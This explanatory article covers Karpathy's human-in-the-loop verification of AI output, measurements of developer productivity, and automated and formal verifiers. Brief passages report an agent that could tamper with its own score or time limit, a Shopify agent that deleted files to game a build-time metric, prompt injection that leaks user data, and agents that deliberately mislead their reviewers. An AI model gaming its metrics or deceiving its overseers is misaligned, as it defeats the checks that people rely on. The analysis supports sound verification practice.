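# Andrej Karpathy's generation–verification loop for working with AI

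## What did Karpathy propose in 2025?

In the generation–verification loop, an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a piece of work, and a person verifies that it is correct and is what they wanted before the system goes on to the next piece. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the loop in June 2025 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students and founders. He presented it as the way people already worked with AI, and said that good software should speed it up.

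Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He later led AI at Tesla. When he left, Fortune (2022) reported that he had been central to the plans for a self-driving car and a humanoid robot. According to his website, he worked at OpenAI again in 2023 and 2024 and then started Eureka Labs, a company for AI and education. He gave the talk on 17 June 2025 at AI Startup School, an event in San Francisco run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which posted the video two days later.

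Most of his examples came from programming with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that are trained on text and produce text or code in response to a prompt. An agent is an LLM that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Programmers usually inspect the resulting changes as a diff, which shows additions to a file in green and removals in red.

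### The loop

Karpathy told the audience that people now cooperate with AIs, and that in most cases "they are doing the generation and we as humans are doing the verification". He said people have good reason to speed up this loop, because the faster it runs, the more work they get done. He saw two main ways to do this.

One of Karpathy's proposals was to speed up the checking, especially with graphical interfaces. He argued that reading text takes effort, whereas looking at things uses the brain's visual processing and is "a highway to your brain". A programmer who sees a change in red and green and accepts or rejects it with one keyboard shortcut checks it faster than one who has to read about it in a chat window and type a reply.

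The other is to "keep the AI on the leash", his phrase for limiting how much an AI does before a human checks it. He thought many people were getting far too excited about agents. A 1,000-line diff was no use to him, because even though it arrived instantly, he still had to make sure that it introduced no bugs, did the correct thing and opened no security holes. "I'm still the bottleneck", he said. He therefore worked in small increments, one concrete thing at a time, and was wary of overly large diffs.

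Karpathy's talk dealt almost entirely with the loop's speed, which is a separate matter from its safety. He argued that if human review is the slow step, generating code faster adds very little. He named security among the things he had to check, but gave no evidence on how often a person reading a diff finds the problems in it.

Karpathy also applied the idea of a leash to prompts. If a prompt is vague, the AI may produce something the user didn't want. The check then fails, the user asks again, and the cycle can repeat. Spending a little more time on a concrete prompt makes the first check more likely to succeed. Karpathy had found this advice in a blog post on working with LLMs and expected many people to develop similar habits.

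His example from outside programming was teaching. He did not think it worked to ask ChatGPT to teach you physics, because the AI "gets lost in the woods". He wanted two applications, one in which a teacher creates a course with the AI's help and another that serves the course to students. The teacher can check the course, and its syllabus then constrains the AI tutor. The loop is looser here than in programming because nobody checks each answer a student receives.

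### Why he wanted a human there

Karpathy described LLMs as "people spirits", simulations of people built from text that people have written. He said they hold far more knowledge than any one person, and compared their memory to that of the savant in the film *Rain Man*. But he said they also make things up and are poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge. Their ability is "jagged", in that models that outdo humans on some hard problems also make errors such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or that "strawberry" contains two r's. A new colleague learns over months how an organisation works, but an LLM starts each session without what it picked up in the last one, unless someone supplies it again. LLMs are also gullible, so a model may follow instructions that someone has planted in a text it reads (an attack known as prompt injection) and leak its user's data.

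The unevenness of LLMs' abilities best explains why Karpathy wanted to see every piece of work. With a human colleague, success on a hard task is decent evidence of competence on an easier one. Karpathy wrote in an earlier post that people's abilities mostly go together and improve together, but that it is not always obvious which tasks an LLM will fail. Shawn Wang reproduced the post in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), his newsletter account of the talk. In it, Karpathy advised using the models for what they do well, watching for the jagged edges and keeping a human in the loop.

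His second reason came from self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at Waymo, the self-driving car company, took him for a drive of about half an hour on highways and city streets around Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he told the audience, the industry was still working on it, and even the Waymo cars that looked driverless depended on a good deal of remote operation and human help. One of his slides, in Wang's transcription, put the lesson in code: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In programming, "any" is true if at least one case succeeds, and "all" is true only if every case does. One good drive is therefore enough for a demo, but a product must also handle the cases the demo didn't include.

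Karpathy was "very concerned" when he heard people call 2025 "the year of agents". He preferred "the decade of agents", with humans in the loop and careful work, because he considered software tricky in the same way as driving. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a single, difficult industry. Karpathy did not discuss the fact that a programmer can discard a bad diff before anyone runs it, whereas a driver can't undo a mistake at a junction. A failure rate that would keep a car off the road can therefore be tolerable in software.

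### Partial autonomy

He therefore proposed building what he called partial autonomy apps, in which the AI does part of a task alone and a human supervises the rest. His example was Cursor, a code editor with LLMs built in. A programmer can still do everything by hand in it. Cursor collects the relevant parts of the project for the LLM and coordinates several models, including some that search the files and others that apply changes. It shows those changes as diffs.

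It also has what Karpathy called an autonomy slider, a control with which the user sets how much the AI may do between checks. Cursor had four positions:

- Tab completion: the AI suggests how to continue what the programmer is typing, and the programmer stays mostly in charge.
- Command-K: the AI changes a chunk of code that the programmer has selected.
- Command-L: the AI changes a whole file.
- Command-I: the AI works as an agent and may change anything in the project.

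The user picks a position to suit the difficulty of the task. Perplexity, a search tool that answers questions with citations, offered three: a quick search, "research", and "deep research", which takes about ten minutes. Like the diff, the citations let the user check the output. Karpathy counted Tesla's Autopilot as another such product. Its instrument panel shows the driver what the neural network detects, and the system gradually took on more of the driving during his five years at the company.

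He expected a lot of software to become partially autonomous. He asked its makers to consider whether an LLM can see everything in the product that a human can see and act in all the ways a human can, and whether humans can supervise what it does. For most software, supervision was an open design problem. Programmers could already review changes in a diff, but he did not know what a diff would look like in Photoshop.

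Karpathy compared the approach to the Iron Man suit, which Tony Stark can wear and steer as an extension of himself, but which can also fly off and act alone. Because LLMs are fallible, he advised developers to build "less Iron Man robots and more Iron Man suits." He meant fewer flashy demonstrations of autonomous agents and more products with custom interfaces that keep the human's generation–verification loop very fast.

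He said this advice applied "at this stage". Developers should remember that it was "in principle possible to automate this work", and should plan how their product could become more autonomous over time. At the end of the talk he predicted that the slider would move from left to right, toward more autonomy, over roughly the next decade. A human had to check each piece because the models of 2025 were unreliable, and he expected this to become less of a problem.

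### The loop and vibe coding

Karpathy was already known for the phrase "vibe coding", which seems to recommend the opposite. He had coined it in February 2025 for programming in which the user asks an LLM for code, accepts all the changes without reading them, and pastes back any error messages until the program runs. Many people soon used the term for any programming with AI. In March 2025 the software developer Simon Willison objected that it meant code the user had not reviewed. If someone had reviewed, tested and understood every line, he considered the LLM only a typing assistant. Karpathy replied that he rarely went "full out vibe coding", and that more often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

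In the talk, Karpathy said vibe coding was great for a small custom program when "you just want to wing it because it's a Saturday". He had made a simple iPhone app that way in a day, without knowing Swift, the language it was written in. He kept the AI on a leash when he was "actually trying to get work done". A vibe coder checks whether the program seems to run but skips what Karpathy meant by verification, which is examining the code.

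A faster loop would have saved Karpathy little time on MenuGen, one of his own vibe-coded projects, which takes a photograph of a restaurant menu and generates pictures of the dishes. He had a demonstration running on his laptop within a few hours. He then spent another week adding logins, payments and a web address, and most of that week went on clicking through the settings pages of other companies' services rather than writing or checking code.

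### First reactions

The loop took up two minutes and 20 seconds of the 39-and-a-half-minute talk, according to the chapter list published with the video. Karpathy doubted that the subject got the attention it deserved. The first write-ups led with "Software 3.0", his name for the idea that prompts in plain English are now a kind of program, and mentioned his caution further down. Wang summarized the close of the talk as more partial autonomy and fewer "flashy demos that don't work". Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* (2025), a community article published the same day as the video, presented the talk as a warning against the hype about full automation. In Brown CS's *Providence To San Francisco* (2026), one of the 2,500 students invited to the event called the talk the best of the keynotes and reported that most of the people they had asked agreed.

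Developers liked the practical advice. On Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site for programmers, the moderator, dang, singled out the autonomy slider in the main thread on the video, *Andrej Karpathy: Software in the era of AI* (2025). Marton Trencseni, a data science manager, rejected one of the talk's larger claims in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (2025). He argued that neural networks had not broadly replaced ordinary code, and that operating systems, browsers and games still ran on hand-written logic. But he thought Karpathy was "spot-on" about the human's role as checker, and he saw the big opportunity in tools for faster verification.

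The blogger lennxa, in *Karpathy Software 3.0 Talk*, found the slide on the loop the most striking. lennxa wrote that a frontier model that tries a hard problem many times will solve it some of the time, and gave the example of an LLM that found a previously unknown security flaw in about one attempt out of 100. The difficulty is telling which attempt succeeded. lennxa sometimes asked for large changes, but checked a plan first, and expected that people would one day willingly let AI off the leash.

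The sceptics objected to different things. In an earlier Hacker News thread, *Andrej Karpathy's talk on the future of the industry* (2025), a user called autobodie said the whole talk lacked objectivity and was suited to building hype, while another, Karrot_Kream, thought it was well grounded and placed it midway between AI's boosters and its doomers. A third, alganet, disliked the leash itself: "I don't want control, I want to understand it." That objection has some force, because a person can check that each small diff works and still, after a few hundred of them, not know how the program fits together. Karpathy's reply to Willison in March suggests that he shared this concern, but he gave no advice on it in the talk.

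Others questioned who should check the AI's work, and how closely. In the main thread, practal wanted machines to do the checking where possible. jwblackwell had the LLM write small chunks of code with tests, tried the product by hand, and mostly did not read the code.

The commenter sothatsit challenged this most directly and was happiest with a longer loop. This user found working side by side with an LLM tedious and wrote that "often my brain just turns off" while waiting for a response. Sothatsit preferred to hand over a whole problem, do something else, and come back later to correct or accept the result. In Karpathy's example, 1,000 lines arrived at once, so the human caused all the delay. When the model takes minutes, a tight loop also leaves the human idle. Another commenter, geeunits, replied that the two views didn't really conflict, because a tighter loop need not mean more exchanges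 between the person and the AI.

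## Why would smaller steps and faster checking get more done?

Karpathy gave his reasons in a post on X on 4 June 2025, thirteen days before the talk. Blockchain.News, in *Balajis Highlights the 'Verification Gap' in AI Creation* (2025), reported that the post referred to the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, who had written about a gap between making something and checking its quality. Srinivasan made a similar point in a list that appeared that month in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025). He wrote that prompting and verifying were the new bottleneck, because AI does the middle of a task and leaves both ends to people, and he expected companies to shift their spending towards those ends.

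In the post, which survives as a long quotation in Vukutu's *Doing and thinking*, Karpathy divided creative work into generation and discrimination. He took the words from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. A painter generates by making a brush stroke, then discriminates by looking for a while to see whether the painting is better. Karpathy wrote that LLMs had made generation nearly instant in coding but had done very little to help with discrimination. Someone still had to stare at the result and decide whether it was good.

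How hard it is to check AI output depends on the medium. Karpathy thought images were by far the easiest, since people who build image generators can lay out giant grids of results and compare them quickly. Text is harder because even someone who skims has to read it and, especially with code, reason about it. He suspected audio was harder still, because a listener has to hear it in order. This ranking was his impression, and it fits some kinds of checking better than others. Most people can say which of two pictures they prefer, for example, but it takes years of training to tell whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

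His main criticism of LLMs as coders was that they "casually spit out *way* too much code", as if nobody had to check it. He wanted the model to help break a problem into small steps that are easier to verify. In the talk he asked users and toolmakers to keep the loop fast, but in the post he put much of that responsibility on the model.

He also argued that programmers spend most of their time staring at code, holding it in their heads and thinking through edge cases, while people who don't code think the job is writing it. He cited Amdahl's law to argue that speeding up only the writing barely speeds up the whole job.

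The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if *s* is infinite, the gain can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical 10-hour job, writing takes 3 hours and checking takes 7. If an LLM did the writing in no time, the job would still take 7 hours, a speed-up of 10/7, or 1.43, and a faster model couldn't improve on that. Halving the checking time as well would bring the job down to 3.5 hours, a speed-up of 2.86. Halving only the checking time would give a speed-up of 10/6.5, or 1.54, which is more than the gain from eliminating the writing time.

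The calculation assumes that checking still takes 7 hours when an AI has written the code. It may take longer, because a programmer who writes a function has thought about much of it by the end, while someone reading an AI's version hasn't. If checking rose to 10 hours, the programmer would save no time even if the AI wrote the code instantly. Karpathy's "discrimination" also includes pacing back and forth and thinking, as well as inspecting finished work. People do some of that thinking before they write anything, and a diff in red and green doesn't make that part much faster.

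### One change at a time

Karpathy had already described how he kept the steps small. Grady (2025), in *Coding with LLMs*, copied out the routine on 2 May, and it applies to code that Karpathy "professionally" cared about, as opposed to vibe coding:

1. Give the model everything relevant. In a small project this can mean every file, while in a large one it can take a while to assemble.
2. Describe the next single, concrete change. Ask for a few approaches with their pros and cons, but no code yet.
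3. Pick an approach and ask for a first draft.
4. Review the draft and learn from it. Look up unfamiliar functions in their documentation, ask for explanations and changes, and go back to try another approach if necessary.
5. Test the code.
6. Commit it to Git, a system that saves versions of a project so that the programmer can return to them.

The programmer then asks the model what to do next and starts again. Karpathy called this "a very tight leash" on an over-eager junior intern who knows a huge amount about software but also "bullshits you all the time".

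The second step adds a check before any code is written. Karpathy included it because there are usually several ways to make a change and the model's judgement about them is "not always great". The programmer can reject a bad approach in the time it takes to read a paragraph. The commit at the end limits the damage from a later mistake, since the programmer can go back to the last version that worked.

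Karpathy stressed being "slow, defensive, careful, paranoid", and in June he advised making the loop very fast. Programmers can do both if each change is small, because even a careful review of a small change doesn't take long. He also wanted programmers to take every chance to learn from the code rather than delegate. That partly answers the Hacker News user who wanted to understand the AI's work more than control it, though learning this way makes each turn of the loop slower.

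### How much to hand over at once

Karpathy gave no figures for how much a large diff slows the work, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. A job has ten parts, and each takes 10 minutes to check. Every hand-over between the person and the AI takes another 2 minutes, and generation takes no time. If a check finds any fault, the AI redoes the whole batch and the person checks it all again.

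Suppose each part has a 90% chance of being right. If the parts are checked one at a time, each attempt takes 12 minutes and each part needs 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the ten parts take about 133 minutes. If the AI delivers all ten together, each attempt takes 102 minutes, and the chance that every part is right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the job takes about 293 minutes on average.

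At 99% reliability, the large batch wins, with about 113 minutes against 121. The table gives the expected minutes for some sizes in between.

| Chance that each part is right | One part at a time | Two at a time | Five at a time | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 133 | 136 | 176 | 293 |
| 95% | 126 | 122 | 134 | 170 |
| 99% | 121 | 112 | 109 | 113 |

How much work to give the AI at once therefore depends on how reliable it is. Doing all ten parts together becomes faster than doing them one at a time once reliability passes about 98.2%, and at 99% batches of five are faster than either. lennxa made the same point, writing that how much to accept "comes down to 9s of reliability", meaning the number of nines in a figure such as 99.9%.

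The advantage of small steps also depends on how long each hand-over takes. If each one took 20 minutes because the user had to wait for the model, then even at 90% reliability, handing over one part at a time would take 333 minutes, while batches of five would take only 237. This supports the Hacker News commenter who found short exchanges tedious and preferred to hand over a whole problem.

The same reasoning applies to Karpathy's advice to write concrete prompts. If each cycle takes 12 minutes and a vague prompt works half the time, getting a working result takes 24 minutes on average. A more concrete prompt that works, say, 80% of the time cuts the average to 15 minutes, so it is worth writing if it takes less than nine extra minutes.

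Some of the assumptions are unrealistic, especially the one that a single fault spoils the whole batch. If the AI could redo only the faulty parts, and the person had to recheck only those, handing over all ten parts at once would take about 115 minutes at 90% reliability, less than the 133 for single parts. The case for small steps is therefore strongest where faults are hard to isolate. That is often true of code, where later parts rely on earlier ones, but not of ten unrelated product descriptions.

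The example also treats faults as independent. In practice, an AI that has misread a request may get all ten parts wrong, and checking the first part would save the time spent checking the other nine. Lastly, the example assumes the person notices every fault. A tired reviewer who missed some would finish sooner but leave them in the code.

### Faster checks

Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) tested Karpathy's idea that people can check things faster by looking than by reading. In *CHARTCAP*, they used AI models to write detailed captions for 565,000 charts, most of them from scientific papers and other real documents. They wanted people to verify the captions in the test set, but comparing a dense paragraph with a chart is slow. So they had Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each caption into code that drew a new chart, and a reviewer compared it with the original by eye. If the caption had a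 value wrong or left out a line, the new chart should look different.

On 100 randomly chosen pairs, direct comparison took about 145 seconds per pair and the visual method took 6, so the visual method was roughly 24 times as fast. The team applied it to 68,000 samples and kept 56,000. At those rates, 68,000 direct comparisons would take about 2,700 hours, and the same number of visual comparisons would take about 113.

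Every caption the visual check accepted was correct, which is a precision of 100%. It rejected one correct caption in ten, for example because the model made a mistake in the drawing code, so its recall was 90%. The method's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 94.7%.

A dataset can do without those captions, but a programmer who rejected a tenth of all good changes would send a lot of good work back to be redone. The perfect precision also rests on few cases. In a separate inspection, Lim and colleagues found the step that extracts information from the charts was 94% accurate. If the captions had a similar error rate, only about six of the 100 would have been wrong, and catching all six is weak evidence that the method would catch nearly all of them if there were thousands.

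The study is still good support for Karpathy's claim that a different presentation can make checking much faster. The new presentation worked because code can redraw a chart from a full description, so the redrawn chart shows any error in the description. Some software faults are similarly visible on screen when a programmer runs the program. Security holes usually aren't, and Karpathy said security was one of the things he had to check in a 1,000-line diff.

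A person can also save time by checking something smaller that controls the rest, as the teacher does by auditing the course in Karpathy's example of an AI tutor. The audit takes no longer for a large class than for a small one. If it takes 40 hours, that is 4 hours per student in a class of ten and under two and a half minutes in a class of 1,000. Asking an LLM to suggest approaches before it writes code saves time in a similar way. In both cases the person checks the plan, but a sound plan can still lead to a wrong answer from the tutor or a faulty program.

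### Measurements of programmers at work

The best-known evidence that AI can speed up writing code without speeding up the work as a whole comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial run between February and June 2025. It involved 16 developers working on mature open-source projects, with an average of five years' experience on those projects. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

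The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The 19% figure is imprecise, and Domenic, one of the participants, gave a 95% confidence interval that runs from a slowdown of about 2% to one of about 40%.

This result would be expected if checking and correcting the AI's work took more time than the AI saved. In the invented ten-hour job, if writing took no time but the whole job took 19% longer, prompting, waiting, checking and repair would take 11.9 hours, instead of the original 7 hours of checking. But the 19% covers the whole task, so we can't tell from it how much of the delay came from checking. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience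 with AI tools. The trial also compared AI with no AI, rather than small steps with large ones, so it doesn't test whether keeping the AI on a short leash helps.

It does give a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of what makes them faster. Experienced people working on code they knew well were wrong about whether AI had sped them up, even after they had finished. Karpathy is a very skilled programmer, but he did not time himself either, so his account of what speeds up his work could also be wrong.

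The 19% figure was measured with tools that are now old. METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment will understate the gain. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though METR's data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

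TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the second experiment's sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go substantially faster with AI, which suggests they had some sense of where the tools would help. The developer with the highest estimate gained 25%, though that result is probably partly luck. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned against posts that wrongly said METR had claimed to find an 18% boost. The estimated gains are small compared with the speed at which an LLM writes code, as Amdahl's law would predict if people still spent most of their time on other parts of the job. That reading is tentative because of the experiment's recruitment problem, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

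Similar concerns have appeared outside programming. Researchers cited by MIT Sloan argue that the ability to stand behind what AI produces will set companies apart more than the ability to deploy it. Their reason is that people have limited time and experience for checking AI's output, and the gap between what AI can produce and what people can properly check is widening.

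## Does the checker have to be a human?

In his June 2025 talk, Karpathy gave the checking to people because the models of the time made too many mistakes. Those mistakes are a reason to check the models' work, but they don't mean a person has to do it. A test suite can also check code, and it can run thousands of times. Over the next ten months, Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents. For some kinds of work, he came to recommend an automated verifier, a program that checks results without a human.

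### Karpathy's change of practice

In October 2025, Karpathy still wrote most of his code himself. He had found agents unhelpful for nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's article *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

A month later, Karpathy argued in *Verifiability*, a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November, that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A neural network can practise a task if the environment is resettable (it can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Making a program faster meets all three conditions, because an agent can restore the old version, run the new one in seconds and time it. Choosing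 a company's strategy meets none of them. Karpathy used this idea to explain why LLMs' abilities are jagged, advancing quickly in mathematics and code but lagging in tasks that need creativity or common sense.

The post was about training, but the conditions also matter once a model is in use. A program that can score attempts well enough to train a model can often check the finished work too.

In January 2026, Karpathy wrote on X that he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent coding in December. He still told people with code that mattered to watch the agents "like a hawk". According to The Decoder's summary, the agents now made fewer syntax errors and more conceptual ones. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without asking, or wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

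In an April 2026 interview at an event run by the investor Sequoia Capital, Andrej Karpathy said that in December the chunks of code "just came out fine", so he asked for larger ones, until he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected one. Larger batches also became more worthwhile in the invented ten-part job as reliability rose. But Karpathy said he trusted the system more and more, too, and someone who checks less will find fewer mistakes. METR's measurements suggest that the models did also improve. In November 2026 it reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

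### A score as the verifier

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which leaves the human out of the inner loop. His description, quoted by turab45 in *karpathy/autoresearch*, says an AI agent gets "a small but real LLM training setup" and experiments on it overnight. The agent edits the training code and trains a model for exactly five minutes. A program then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved and restores the old code if not, then tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

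The fixed training time makes the experiments comparable. Without it, the agent could improve the score simply by training for longer.

Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. If a person had needed ten minutes to judge each experiment, judging all 700 would have taken about 117 hours, and judging only the 20 successes would have taken just over three. Testing the changes on the larger model was also a useful second check, because an agent that keeps whatever lowers the score will keep some changes that were lucky, and those are less likely to help a different model.

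Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for tuning AI models automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they had no LLM to write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. Low read the code and thought there was too much hype, since most of the agent's changes adjusted settings such as learning rates. Low also noticed that only the written instructions stopped the agent from removing the time limit or tampering with the score. The instructions were enough in this case, but an automated verifier is safer if the agent can't edit it.

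Karpathy changed his advice after one night of automated experiments found adjustments that he had missed in months of tuning by hand. In 2025 he had called himself the bottleneck and asked for smaller diffs. As The Decoder reported in *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he later said that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", at least where objective metrics exist. He did not expect the same gains in less measurable work, and said that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

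The method also works on ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old system for turning templates into web pages. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, counted 93 saved changes from around 120 experiments. The changes made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks and cut the number of objects it created in memory by 61%. The agent needed a benchmark to show whether Liquid was faster and 974 unit tests to show whether it still worked. Willison thought the effort would have been impossible without the tests.

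Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the changes may suit the benchmark better than real use. Scoring only speed caused problems in another case at the company. An engineer writing for Shopify set an agent to reduce the build time for a set of interface components from 19.1 seconds. The agent's "ugly hacks" included removing a lot of files, which made the build faster but unacceptable. The agent also found that one step was processing all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The engineer threw out the hacks, kept the good ideas and ended up with a build that was 65% faster.

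### Proof as the verifier

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A function that takes a 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a thousand tests cover a tiny fraction of them. Formal verification can cover them all. Someone states in mathematical language what the program must do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that it does so. A fairly small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the last.

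On the day the video of Karpathy's talk appeared, the Hacker News commenter practal proposed this as the answer to the human bottleneck. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) made the case in more detail. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it, and he thought LLMs suited the job because their errors do little harm. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Testing also doesn't show when to stop. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, told Latent Space in *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing tools find a great many problems but "you're never quite sure" whether they have found them all.

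The main obstacle used to be that proofs about real software took experts years. In October 2026 Anthropic, which Karpathy had joined in May, published results from a project with the start-up Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, put the proofs at a billion lines. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need a million hours to read them, but the proof checker makes this unnecessary by checking them automatically.

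According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The guarantee is valuable because memory errors are a common source of security holes, but it doesn't establish that the libraries are correct. A library can run without crashing and still return the wrong answer. Keles therefore wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties they have verified.

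*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two things that a proof checker can't settle. The first is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude produced roughly the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the code.

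The other is whether the stated property is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from research on translating mathematics into formal language, in which an AI was given a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would be right to accept it. Someone has to read the statement to notice that it no longer means what it should.

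Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit when people value careful specifications, but the example still holds. Formal verification lets a person read a statement about a program instead of the program itself, which can save a lot of checking when the statement is short and the program is long. It saves less if the statement is long and technical, or if an AI wrote it.

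### Reviewing evidence

Most software requirements are never written as theorems. In the April interview, Karpathy used the term "agentic engineering" for directing fallible agents without lowering the standards of professional software. Vibe coding lets anyone make something, he said, but an agentic engineer isn't allowed to introduce security holes and is "still responsible" for the software. He did not give a procedure for meeting that responsibility, but two programmers who write about their work with agents have each proposed one.

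The software engineer Addy Osmani wants people to spend less time on individual lines of code and more on building checks that the agent can run itself. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) emphasizes end-to-end tests most. These go through the program as a user would, for example by signing up, buying something and looking for the confirmation. He also recommends property-based tests, in which the programmer states a rule, such as that an account balance never becomes negative, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. This helps because an agent that writes its own test examples tends to choose ones that fit its understanding of the task. The agent corrects the errors these tests reveal before a person reviews the evidence from them along with the diff.

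In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) wants people to decide beforehand what the product should do, and afterwards to still read the code where automated checks are weak or a mistake would do serious harm. Under his sample instructions, the agent may not change logins, billing or the existing tests, or merge its own work. It must list the checks it ran, the remaining risks and any decision it needs from a person.

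Niko Matsakis, who works on the Rust programming language, describes a way to handle requirements that a program can't check, such as that a warning must appear "in a prominent fashion" on every relevant form. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), he lets the agent judge whether the code meets such a requirement, but makes it write an evidence file with its reasons and the code, tests or other inputs it relied on. An automated check confirms that the file exists and that those inputs haven't changed. If any input has changed, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Other agents can later check the reasoning for mistakes, which is why Matsakis calls the method a ratchet.

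The automated check doesn't assess whether the agent's reasons are good. If the agent misunderstood the requirement, its code, tests and explanation may all contain the same misunderstanding and so agree with one another. Matsakis reduces this risk by having agents consult a person before editing a requirement, and confirm that they and the person agree on it before writing the code. Evidence from an agent that deliberately misleads its reviewer is a harder problem.

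### When a good score isn't a good result

A simple model shows how much an imperfect verifier can cost. An agent makes *N* attempts at a task, and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, assume that score and quality both follow a normal distribution, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Quality *Q* then depends on the score *S* as follows:

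*Q* = ρ*S* + √(1 − ρ²) *E*

*E* is the part of quality that the score doesn't reflect. Picking the highest *S* favours neither high nor low values of *E*, so *E* averages zero in the chosen attempt. The expected quality of that attempt is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect verifier would pick the best attempt, whose expected quality equals the expected highest score because *S* and *Q* have the same distribution. So a verifier with a correlation of ρ yields only the fraction ρ of the possible gain, however many attempts the agent makes.

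With ten attempts, a perfect verifier gains about 1.54 standard deviations over a random pick, and a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.77. The perfect verifier would gain more than 0.77 with only three attempts. The weaker one would need between 500 and 600 attempts to gain 1.54.

Real verifiers follow the rule only loosely. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on AI-generated video, the correlation explained about 63% of the variation in how much of the possible gain a verifier recovered. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, proved the same result and then found cases far from it in both directions. A verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect one would have, while LLM judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74%, because they were good at recognising the best answers. A judge can also track quality well across a whole dataset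 but fail to pick out the best answer to a particular question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same top mark will pick one at random, for an average quality of 0.74.

More attempts can even make the result worse. Reddy M and Karmakar generated candidate programs for 60 small tasks and compared choosing among them with a trained verifier, which looked at surface features of the code, and choosing by running the code. With 2,048 candidates, running the code raised the average quality of the chosen program from 0.08 to 0.83. The quality of the trained verifier's choices peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. The scores it gave them kept rising because, with more candidates, it increasingly chose incorrect programs whose surface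 features scored well.

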